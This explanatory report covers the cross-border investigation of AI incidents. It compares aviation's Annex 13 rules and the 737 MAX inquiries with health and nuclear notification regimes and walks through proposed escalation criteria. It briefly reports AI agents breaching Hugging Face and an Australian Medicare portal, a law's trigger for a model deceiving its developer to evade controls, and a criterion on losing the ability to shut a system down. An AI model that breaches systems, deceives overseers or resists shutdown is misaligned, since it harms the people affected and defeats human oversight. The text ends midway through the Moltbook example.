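# International and cross-border investigation of AI incidents: procedures and proposals

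## Why borders complicate the investigation of an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Investigating one across borders means working out what went wrong when the evidence, the engineers who understand the system and the people harmed are in different countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international panel of experts, notes that companies frequently deploy AI systems outside the country that produced them, and that the harm may occur in a third country. Air accidents raise the same difficulty, and states have long had common rules for sharing those investigations, but they have no such rules for AI incidents.

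### Incidents and near misses

The definition above shortens one from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes a company's financial loss. A model can cause an incident before anyone uses it, for instance if its developer infringes copyright in training it.

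A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class near misses as "AI hazards", separate from incidents, together with other circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. The EU AI Act's reporting duties also exclude near misses. They cover only a "serious incident", which means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. But the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near misses (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, includes some of them. Most of its triggers require actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls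 and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if no one has been hurt.

These differences cause problems once an event affects a second country, because it may be a reportable incident under one country's law but not under the other's. Counting incidents is also difficult. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved whether harm from one model across many separate deployments is one incident or many. Two governments that each know only about their own few cases could reasonably treat them as separate incidents and never compare their findings.

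### Safety investigations and other inquiries

A safety investigation looks for the causes of an incident to prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame or liability. The idea comes from civil aviation, where a set of rules called Annex 13 governs accident inquiries. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, makes prevention the sole objective and says any proceedings over blame or liability must run separately. They are kept separate because an engineer who expects her words to turn up in a lawsuit will say as little as she can. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might oversee AI models in use, draws on aviation's separation of airlines, regulators and accident investigators. It argues that without such a separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

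A regulator's enforcement case is meant to establish whether a company broke a rule. Dempsey gives examples from 2026 in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, 15 US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records and said it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy law. Alabama and California later issued subpoenas. These demands may well reveal the causes of the breach, but the attorneys general are looking for violations, so they could leave out a failure that broke no law, even if other developers could learn a lot from it.

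A criminal inquiry needs a suspect and often proof of intent. The US Justice Department has long prosecuted hackers, but it is unclear what happens when the hacker is not human (AP, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). The main US hacking statute requires proof of intentional access without authorisation. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) finds no clear responsible party when an AI system acts by itself. Australia may take a different approach, with a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

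The company's own review is likely to be the best informed of these inquiries, since the company has the logs and employs the people who can read them. The company also chooses the questions and, in most places, decides how much to publish. The EU AI Act obliges providers (roughly, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market) to investigate their own incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement that providers of AI systems report the result, although an EU code of practice asks for more structured reporting from companies with the most powerful general-purpose models.

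### One failure in five countries

A single AI product may involve a developer that trained the model, a cloud host whose data centres run it, a deployer that puts it to use, users, and victims who have never heard of the others. Each may be in a different country.

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A develops a general-purpose model, which runs in data centres in country B. A firm in country C builds the model into an assistant that suggests drug doses, and sells the assistant to hospitals in countries D and E. The developer then updates the model. Over the next month, nine patients in D and three in E receive too much of a drug, and two of the twelve die.

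| Government | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| A (developer) | Training records, tests of the update and the developer's monitoring, so far as A's law lets officials demand them | The patients, and possibly the fact that anyone came to harm |
| B (cloud host) | When the model ran and on which machines, if the host kept those records | What the model was doing for whom, and with what result |
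| C (deployer) | The firm's instructions to the model, its product tests, and complaints from customers in both D and E | What the update changed inside the model |
| D (nine patients) | Medical files, hospital staff, and the doses on the screen | The cause, and the three patients in E |
| E (three patients) | The same kinds of evidence as D, but less of it | The cause, and the nine patients in D |

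C's government is the only one that could easily reach both groups of cases, but nobody in C is ill, so its officials may have no reason to ask. E has three patients and could easily attribute the overdoses to tired staff. The developer, in A, may notice that the update behaves strangely but never learn what followed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same problem in real incidents, where a developer can observe a dangerous event but not the harm, because the harm happens outside its own systems.

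Automated monitoring would only partly help. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In the invented case, those people would be nurses and pharmacists in D and E, who would probably complain to the firm in C or to their own health ministry. Their complaints would reach A only if someone passed them on.

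All five governments could also investigate in good faith and disagree. Investigators in A might find that the update passed its tests and suspect the firm's instructions, while those in C might find that the instructions had not changed and suspect the update. Investigators in D might conclude that doctors trusted doses they should have checked. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a similar split within a single incident. The model's provider has "white box" access to its inner workings, the deploying firm has partial, "grey box" access, and an outside regulator has "black box" access, generally to little more than inputs and outputs. The paper follows all three through each stage of an inquiry to show that investigators with different access can reach different conclusions about the same incident. Borders make this worse because each body of evidence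 then falls under a different legal system, and nobody is in a position to put them together.

### Four gaps

The first gap is that no general duty obliges anyone to tell the affected state, the country where the harm or intrusion took place. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify authorities of breaches by their agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules* (2026). The hearing followed an outcry over OpenAI's slowness to disclose that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare portal. Both companies said they would welcome a legal requirement. Some laws do require reports, but these go to the authority named in the law, such as California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53 or the EU's AI Office for the most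 powerful general-purpose models. In the invented case, a report filed in A would not help a hospital in D unless an official in A forwarded it. Australia now plans a regulator with power to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, as Information Age reports, so the gap may narrow there first.

There is also no rule for deciding who leads. A has the model, C has the product and D has most of the victims, so each has a plausible claim to be the lead state, meaning the country that runs an investigation in which others take part. A's government may also care how the findings affect its own company. Without a rule, governments will probably either run several partial inquiries in parallel or wait, each assuming that another is investigating. A binding rule would have drawbacks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists limits on national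 sovereignty and protracted negotiations among the drawbacks of international coordination, and a government that accepts a foreign lead gives up some control over an inquiry into deaths on its own soil.

The third gap is in access to evidence. D's authorities can order a local hospital to hand over its files, but they have no general right to a developer's records in A. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) argues that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs, which gives them great power over the response and over how clearly anyone can establish liability. What outsiders learn then depends largely on what a company agrees to show them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, judges that the investigations after the Hugging Face breach were voluntary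 and limited, and left important questions open. The gap is not total, since Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office has opened an investigation into the same breach, although OpenAI is a US company.

Some governments have AI safety institutes, which test and study advanced AI systems and whose specialists could interpret such evidence. The UK founded its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It shares methods with its counterparts through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, an announcement from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT). But these specialists need access as well as expertise. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), when developers decline to let the UK institute test a model before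 release, no one is required to report the refusal to Parliament or the public.

Finally, there is no common record of incidents. The closest is OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), a set of 29 criteria that countries can adopt and tailor to their own policies and laws. Tailoring makes the framework easier to adopt, but it also makes reports from different countries harder to compare. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft template focuses on identifying the product by its database entry, serial number or software version, while the OECD's covers more about the setting in which people used the system. D might therefore file its nine cases under a version number and E its three under "human error", a category on the OECD form, and someone reading both files could miss the connection. Public databases do not solve this problem. *From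 Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts them with the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which are based on extensive investigations by specialist teams. The AI databases cover many industries and have no comparable investigators.

### How far existing proposals go

Most current proposals concern reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to set out seven design dimensions, such as who reports, to whom, and whether reporters stay anonymous. Only one of the seven, "post-reporting actions", covers what happens after a report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers of the most capable models notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Gomez and colleagues propose eight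 criteria for sorting incidents into those that require international coordination, those that warrant an alert or other support, and those that need no international response. The criteria do not cover how to investigate an incident once it has been sorted.

The emphasis on reporting is understandable, since investigators can't examine an incident that no one has reported. But it leaves the later steps underdeveloped, and Sidhu and colleagues call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent".

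A few publications propose ways to investigate AI incidents, but fewer address investigation between countries. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve, but its brief addresses US states and the EU as separate regimes. *Beyond Training* takes up a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the EU's system by separating incident reports from liability and setting up independent investigation authorities. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that operates in the physical world, calls for shared procedures that would let investigators trace an event to the organisations responsible for the model, the hardware, the integration and any later modifications. It asks for compatible evidence and procedures, but expressly does not ask countries to adopt identical legal systems or to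 accept each other's approvals automatically.

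## How aviation divides an investigation between countries

Civil aviation has most of the rules that AI lacks for investigating incidents across borders. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) specifies who must notify whom when an airliner crashes abroad, which country leads the investigation and which others may see the evidence. It is the thirteenth edition of a text that ICAO's council first adopted in 1951, and ICAO issued a further amendment in 2026.

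### The treaty behind the rules

Nearly every country has joined the 1944 Chicago Convention. Article 26 requires a state to open an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has a fatal or otherwise serious accident on its territory. That state must let the country where the aircraft is registered send observers, and must give that country the findings.

Annex 13 expands this short duty into a procedure. The word "shall" marks a standard, which states agree to follow, and "should" marks a recommended practice, which they agree only to try to follow. A state can depart from almost anything in the annex if it notifies ICAO of the difference, but no member can opt out of the few duties in Article 26 itself. ICAO doesn't normally take part in investigations. It helps when the responsible states ask, usually as an observer or to clarify the rules, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation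 provisions in Annex 13*.

Under Annex 13, an accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft sustains major damage or goes missing. The annex also covers the "serious incident", an event with a high probability of an accident. According to a note to the definition, it differs from an accident "only in the result". A serious incident in aviation is therefore a kind of near miss, which is almost the opposite of what the term means in the EU AI Act. States must investigate serious incidents if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg (paragraph 5.1.2).

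The thirteenth edition also extends the rules to certain remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026. For these aircraft, the evidence includes the ground station and the data link as well as the wreckage (paragraph 5.6), so some of it may be far from the crash.

### From the crash site to a lead country

Five states can have a role in one accident, although a single country often fills several of the roles:

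- The state of occurrence is the country in whose territory the accident happens.
- The state of registry is the country whose register lists the aircraft.
- The state of the operator is where the airline has its principal place of business. It has a separate role only if it differs from the state of registry, as it may with a leased aircraft.
- The state of design has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the aircraft's design.
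- The state of manufacture has jurisdiction over the organisation that carries out final assembly.

The state of occurrence acts first and must protect the evidence and keep the wreckage in safe custody (paragraph 3.3). Any of the other four states can ask it to leave the evidence and wreckage undisturbed until that state's own representative has inspected them. The state of occurrence must comply as far as practicable, though it may move the aircraft to free people or remove a danger (3.4).

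It also has to notify the other four states and, for larger aircraft, ICAO "with a minimum of delay" (4.1). The notice gives the aircraft's model and serial number, the numbers of dead and injured, and a way to reach the investigators at any time. If details are missing, officials must send what they have without waiting and add the rest later (4.2).

The state of occurrence may not know that anything happened, for example when a crew briefly loses control of an aircraft over one country and reports it only after landing in another. The state of registry or of the operator must then notify the state of occurrence. Every state that receives a notice must send back any relevant information it holds on the aircraft and crew, and say whether it intends to take part in the investigation (4.6).

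The state of occurrence then opens the investigation and is responsible for running it (5.1). It can delegate all or part of the work to another state or a regional investigation body if both sides agree. A small country with no experience of a large crash might well choose to delegate. If the accident happened over the high seas, or nobody can establish where it happened, the state of registry leads instead (5.3).

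If the state of occurrence neither investigates nor delegates, the other four states, in a fixed order starting with the state of registry, may ask it in writing to hand over the investigation. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, the state that asked should go ahead with whatever information is available (5.1.3). But this is only a recommended practice, and according to a note, it does not necessarily give the investigating state access to the site, the wreckage or other evidence in the territory of the state of occurrence.

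The country leading the investigation must work through an investigation authority that is independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere (3.2). The authority names an investigator-in-charge, who has unrestricted control over the wreckage and the recordings (5.6). The authority also decides how far to take the investigation, based on the safety lessons it expects to learn (5.4).

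### What the other countries may do

The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative, who normally comes from that country's own investigation authority (5.18). Each must appoint one if the aircraft is over 2,250 kg and the lead state asks it to take part (5.22). Any other country may also appoint one if it supplies information, facilities or experts at the lead state's request (5.23), but the lead state may limit that country's role to the matters it helped with.

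Accredited representatives bring advisers, and the states of design and manufacture may choose theirs from people the manufacturer proposes (5.20). Boeing's engineers join inquiries into Boeing crashes this way. Investigators need them because few outsiders know the aircraft as well, but the engineers work under the supervision of their government's representative (5.24.1). The company takes part in its own right only if neither state appoints anyone, in which case the lead state should invite it directly (5.21).

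Under paragraph 5.25, an accredited representative may:

- visit the scene and examine the wreckage
- obtain witness information and suggest areas of questioning
- see all relevant evidence as soon as possible, and receive copies of all pertinent documents
- take part in reading the recorders, and in tests and simulations away from the site
- attend progress meetings, including deliberations on causes and recommendations
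- make submissions on any part of the investigation.

These rights are broad, but they do not include questioning witnesses directly. Representatives must work under the control of the investigator-in-charge and hand over all their relevant information. They may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the lead state's express consent (5.26), and no state may circulate the draft report without that consent (6.2). Representatives may still report to their own governments to make safety action easier, so a US representative who learns of a defect can alert the US regulator while the inquiry remains confidential.

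The lead state sends the draft final report to the states that took part and invites their comments, but they cannot veto the result. It must then either amend the text to include the substance of a comment or, if the commenting state wishes, append the comment to the report (6.3). The manufacturer and the airline should also get a chance to comment, through their governments.

Countries whose citizens died or suffered serious injury have much narrower rights (5.27). They may send an expert, who can visit the scene, follow the progress of the investigation, see the facts the lead state has approved for public release, and receive the final report. The expert has no right to join the analysis or comment on the draft.

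### Deadlines

| Step | Time limit | Paragraph | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary report to the other states involved and to ICAO, for aircraft over 2,250 kg | 30 days after the accident, or at once if it directly affects safety | 7.1, 7.4 | Standard |
| Public preliminary report, for accidents that draw heightened public attention | 30 days after the accident | 5.4.6 | Recommended practice |
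| Comments on the draft final report | 30 days from sending, or 60 if a state needs longer | 6.3 | Standard |
| Public final report | As soon as possible and, "if possible", within 12 months | 6.5 | Standard |
| Interim public statement, if the final report is late | Each anniversary of the accident | 6.6 | Standard |
| Reply to a safety recommendation | 90 days from the date of the letter | 6.10 | Standard |

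The deadline for the final report is the least strict, and a lead state can miss it by years so long as it issues its annual statements. If it publishes neither a report nor a statement within a reasonable time, a participating state may ask it for consent to release the safety issues itself, and may go ahead if it gets no reply within 30 days (6.6.1).

At any stage of an investigation, the lead state must recommend any urgent preventive measures to the relevant authorities, in any country (6.8). Other participating states may issue their own recommendations after coordinating with the lead state (6.8.1). The recipient of a recommendation must explain what it will do or why it will do nothing, but it doesn't have to comply.

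### Prevention and protected evidence

Paragraph 3.1 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation, and under the definitions, identifying a "cause" does not imply fault. Any proceedings over blame must be separate (5.4.1). But investigators and courts will often want the same objects, so the annex suggests compromises, such as having a court official carry the recorder to the laboratory and keep legal custody of it throughout.

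Separate proceedings would mean little if prosecutors could simply collect the investigators' files. Paragraph 5.12 therefore restricts the use of certain records for any other purpose. They include:

- cockpit voice and image recordings, with their transcripts
- statements that investigators took from witnesses
- medical and private information
- air traffic control recordings
- investigators' analysis and opinions, and the draft report.

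Cockpit audio can never be made public. For most other uses, each state's designated authority must weigh the benefit of disclosure against the harm to this and future investigations. If a court wants a record, the authority must first be satisfied that the court cannot establish an important fact without it. The authority then considers, among other things, whether the people concerned consent, whether identifying details can be removed, and whether the record points to gross negligence or a crime (Appendix 2).

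The protection covers the investigators' analysis of flight data recorder figures but not the raw figures. Investigators who are asked for a document must, where they can, refer the request to the document's original source (5.12.4), so the investigation does not make an airline's maintenance log harder for a court to obtain. The final report is public. States should consider stopping litigants from using it as evidence of blame, but that too is only a recommended practice. An engineer can therefore speak fairly freely to investigators, but her employer may still be sued on the basis of other evidence.

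### Lion Air flight 610

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes within five months tested these arrangements. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) then repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. It was a domestic flight by an Indonesian airline, so Indonesia was the state of occurrence, registry and operator, and its transport safety committee (KNKT) led the investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) represented the United States, the state of design and manufacture. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) also lists accredited representatives from Australia and Singapore, which gave assistance, and from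 Malaysia, which gave information. Saudi Arabia sent an observer to the search for the flight recorders.

According to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, searchers recovered the flight data recorder from Lion Air flight JT 610 on 1 November but did not find the voice recorder until mid-January. Indonesia kept control of reading the recorders, and ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* (2019) records that Australian specialists supported the download and analysis of both. Tempo's *KNKT Verifies Downloaded FDR Data of Lion Air JT 610 Black Box* (2018) reported that by 5 November the investigators had data covering 19 flights and 1,790 parameters. The preliminary report came out on 28 November, 30 days after the crash, and the final report came out four days before the first anniversary.

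KNKT's report examines the pilots' coordination, the airline's maintenance, a US firm's repair of the sensor, and how Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assessed MCAS before the aircraft entered service. It found that aircraft without an optional display lacked an alert that should have appeared when the two angle sensors disagreed. Boeing's software had left the alert out, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed during certification. KNKT addressed recommendations to seven organisations, including Boeing and the FAA. It also appended Lion Air's comments and a report by the NTSB's specialist in system safety and certification.

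An Indonesian body thus publicly criticized a US company and its regulator, with technical help from a US agency. Annex 13 is meant to achieve roughly this result.

The report also shows why aviation investigates near misses. The aircraft had suffered the same fault on a flight the day before. That crew switched off the automatic trim, which MCAS uses to lower the nose, and flew on to Jakarta by hand. The captain's log entry mentioned three warnings but left out the trim problem and the stall warning that had lasted the whole flight, so the engineers who worked on the aircraft that night had an incomplete account of what was wrong. The rules had a category for such an event, but it could be applied only if someone described the event properly.

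### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, and killed all 157 people on board. One country, Ethiopia, was again the state of occurrence, registry and operator, and its Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) led the investigation. The NTSB appointed an accredited representative and, according to its *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, left the release of all investigative information to the Ethiopian government, as the confidentiality rule requires.

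Ethiopia sent the recorders to Paris, where France's investigation bureau, the BEA, read them. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that Ethiopia did this for independence from the US manufacturer. Under Annex 13, a lead state without adequate facilities should use another country's, considering capability, speed and location (5.7.1), and that country doesn't have to be the state of design. Providing the facilities also entitled France to an accredited representative.

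The preliminary report appeared on 4 April 2019, within the 30-day deadline, according to an NTSB statement to the Senate Commerce Committee. The final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, is dated 23 December 2022, more than three and a half years later.

The EAIB sent the NTSB a first draft in 2021, and the NTSB replied that the draft covered several matters too briefly, mainly human factors, meaning how the crew perceived and handled the emergency. The NTSB found the revised draft still inadequate, so it sent more detailed comments and asked the EAIB to append them. The final report contained only a link to the older, outdated comments, according to NTSB (2022). On 27 December the NTSB published the full comments on its own website, which it called an "unusual step".

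In further comments published a month later, the NTSB objected that the EAIB had added new material after the last draft without letting the NTSB review it, although Annex 13 requires such a review (NTSB, 2023). The NTSB agreed with the EAIB about the role of MCAS but disputed its explanation of why the sensor had failed. The EAIB blamed electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's production. The NTSB concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and torn off its vane, and said that the EAIB had left out the evidence for this. It also called a finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash.

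This account comes from the NTSB, which was a party to the exchange, but France's BEA had similar complaints. It asked the EAIB to append comments saying that the report did not sufficiently address the crew's performance. According to Flightradar24, the BEA believed that inadequate crew actions had played a part, especially before MCAS first activated. The EAIB's statement of probable cause, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, centres on MCAS and the false sensor reading.

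### Tension between the state of occurrence and the state of design

Both countries had a stake in the findings. Those about MCAS reflected on a US company and the US regulator that had approved its aircraft, and those about the pilots reflected on Ethiopia's state-owned airline and its training. The EAIB describes its investigations as independent, but it is responsible to the transport ministry.

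But in September 2019, before either final report, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA arising from the two crashes, so it would be too simple to conclude that it was protecting Boeing. The French criticism also counts against that conclusion, since France is home to the headquarters of Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, and had no obvious reason to shift attention from Boeing's design to the pilots. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that mistakes in design and certification set the stage for the crash, but argues that the report left other potentially useful safety lessons unexplored. That seems the fairest reading of the dispute over the crew. On the narrower technical question of what caused the sensor to fail, the NTSB says it supplied evidence that the final report omits.

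Ethiopia's suspicion of the state of design was reasonable too. The people who best understood MCAS worked for the company that had built it, and under Annex 13 they join an inquiry through their own government. Sending the recorders to Paris made Ethiopia less dependent on them, and the Americans kept their right to take part in the analysis. But the recorders are only part of the evidence, and an investigator who wants to know why engineers made a particular design choice still has to ask the manufacturer.

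Annex 13 gave one state control of the inquiry but provided no way to resolve disputes over the findings. The lead state decided what its report said, and the other participants' main safeguard was the right to have their comments appended. This depended on the lead state's cooperation, since the annex provides no appeal or penalty if it refuses. The other participants could then only make their objections public. The NTSB could do this effectively because it had seen the evidence and the drafts, and had technical staff able to write a detailed rebuttal. Eight Americans died on the flight, but their deaths alone would not have given the US the right to see a draft.

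The delay and the dispute probably did less harm to safety than they might have, because by the time of the final report, the 737 MAX's 20-month grounding had already ended and Boeing had changed MCAS.

### Why the system works

The first condition is a treaty with nearly universal membership. Annex 13 can assign duties to five different states because all five are almost certain to be parties. If an accident happens in a non-member state that won't investigate, the annex recommends only that the state of registry, or another state with a link to the aircraft, try to secure the non-member's cooperation or else investigate without it, using "such information as is available" (5.2).

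The wreckage of an aircraft is usually in one country, which has both the physical evidence and the legal power to secure it, so countries rarely need to negotiate who leads the investigation. AI incidents often have no such site. Even in aviation, a defect that causes crashes in several countries leads to several investigations. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had separate lead states and separate final reports, and Annex 13 did not require anyone to merge them. The NTSB took part in both inquiries because the United States was the state of design, so it could compare the crashes and make recommendations based on both before either inquiry was finished.

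Dividing an investigation between countries works partly because few companies make large airliners, and those companies are in countries with experienced investigators. Officials in Jakarta or Addis Ababa therefore know immediately which foreign agency to call. Each aircraft also has a serial number, an entry on a national register and a design that a regulator has examined, so investigators don't have to work out which version was flying.

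Standard recorders make the evidence comparable. ICAO's rules on aircraft operation specify what recorders must capture, and investigators in Australia or France can read a recorder from an Indonesian or Ethiopian aircraft. Ethiopia, France and the US all worked from the same recordings from flight 302, although they disagreed about what the recordings implied and which parts deserved attention.

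ICAO has built up these rules gradually since the 1951 edition, which came out of technical meetings in 1946 and 1947. According to the amendment history, the rights and obligations of the state of manufacture date from 1965, after ICAO's assembly had asked whether manufacturing countries could make their experts available to others. In 1975, ICAO added protection for certain records and rights for states whose citizens had died in an accident. It added a provision on keeping investigations separate from blame proceedings in 1994 and strengthened it in 2010. The standard on independent investigation authorities dates from 2016.

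## Deciding whether an incident needs more than one country

After an air crash, the aircraft's registration, operator, design and place of assembly determine which states have a role in the investigation. AI incidents have no such markers, so someone has to judge, often before the cause is clear, whether other governments should know about an incident or help with it. Raising an incident from a company or national authority to other governments is called escalation, and public health and nuclear safety have had rules for it for decades.

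### Disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents

The International Health Regulations bind most countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that may become a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the text. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza is enough, and the government must always notify WHO. Officials must put cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and some other diseases through a four-question test. They must do the same with any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows the cause:

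- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to any two of the questions. Under the guidance, an event can count as serious even with few or no human cases, or because the country needs outside help to investigate it. Enquiries from foreign officials or international media are enough for a yes on travel and trade. If officials can't answer yes to two questions, they reassess when they learn more and should keep WHO informed in the meantime.

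A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. It must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so WHO should hear within about three days of a report reaching national officials. Neither limit covers earlier delays, such as local doctors overlooking an outbreak for a month.

After a government notifies WHO, the Director-General decides separately whether to declare an emergency, consulting the country concerned and a committee of experts. Until then, WHO generally keeps the notification from other governments unless it has confirmed international spread or there is another pressing reason to share it. A government can therefore report a suspicion with fairly few immediate consequences. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources and request a first reply from the government within 24 hours.

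The disease list and the four questions date from the 2005 version of the regulations. Amendments from 2024 took effect on 19 September 2025 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). The United States formally rejected the amendments, so it is not bound by them (South Centre, 2025). An AI agreement with a similar opt-out could lose much of its value if the United States used it, because several of the largest AI developers are based there.

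The nuclear rule is simpler. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiation safety in another state. The convention sets no minimum dose or number of casualties. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, point out that the duty to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency does not depend on how severe the accident is at home. A mild leak near a border may therefore require notification when a more serious accident inside a sealed building might not. The seven-level severity scale for nuclear events was introduced in 1990 and is used to communicate with the public.

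### The eight criteria for AI

Gomez and colleagues wrote their proposal for a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, an AI governance group, with The Future Society, a policy non-profit. They later published a shorter version, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They began with 27 possible factors and kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and were possible to assess early. They dropped intent, for instance, because investigators rarely know it at the start and the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

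The criteria form a flowchart with three outcomes. "Escalate" means international mobilisation, "alert" means sending information or offering support, and "discard" means no international response, though a developer or national authority may still follow up.

| Criterion | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI a causal factor? | If not, discard. If the evidence is weak, keep the incident open and gather more |
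| 2. Scope | Is the system in an excluded field, such as defence? | The authors propose no exclusions, so every incident continues |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights (the learned parameters) of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down the system? | Any yes: escalate |
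| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? | If so, assess their combined harm |
| 5. Harm | Has harm in any recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Yes: escalate |
| 6. Spread | Is there confirmed harm in two or more countries, or is harm still spreading across a border? | Harm in two countries: escalate. Still spreading: escalate if containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, otherwise alert |
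| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | Yes: escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Would a narrowly averted incident have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? | Yes to both: alert. Otherwise discard |

Criterion 3 corresponds to the list of diseases that countries must always report. It applies only to dangers that leave little time to act, are likely to cause severe and irreversible harm, and are not fully visible to any one party.

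Under criterion 4, "recent" means about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for similar uses or groups of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. The closest precedent is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms. A bank must classify an incident as major if it affects a critical service and meets set thresholds, which include more than 100,000 clients or 10% of clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and a cost above €100,000. Each month the bank must also look for smaller incidents with the same apparent root cause, and treat them as major if together they meet the test within six months. Banks can check most of this from their own records, which AI developers often can't do.

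For criterion 7, assessors estimate D, the share of the change that nobody can undo, at each of four stages of recovery: stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring institutions and public trust. D runs from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). If nobody can regain control, D is 1 for the later stages too. Early on, assessors use the worst-case figure consistent with the first reports and revise it later. The reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping options open has value in itself when damage may be permanent and its consequences are uncertain. But the flowchart only tests whether D is above zero. On worst-case estimates it nearly always will be, so the decision depends on whether the lasting harm affects other countries.

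### One case through the flowchart

In January 2026, security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. It held about 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages and 1.5 million access tokens, which are digital keys to accounts. Anyone with the tokens could have impersonated users' agents, some of which had financial permissions. Moltbook secured the database within hours. Gomez and colleagues assessed the incident as follows:

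1. AI was arguably a causal factor, with low to medium confidence, because this could also be an ordinary security failure. Continue.
2. No exclusion applied. Continue.
3. Nobody had obtained help with a weapon, taken a model's weights or lost control of a system. Continue.
4. No earlier incident had the same root cause, so they assessed this one alone.
5. There was harm to privacy and finances, but only at level 2 or 3. Continue.
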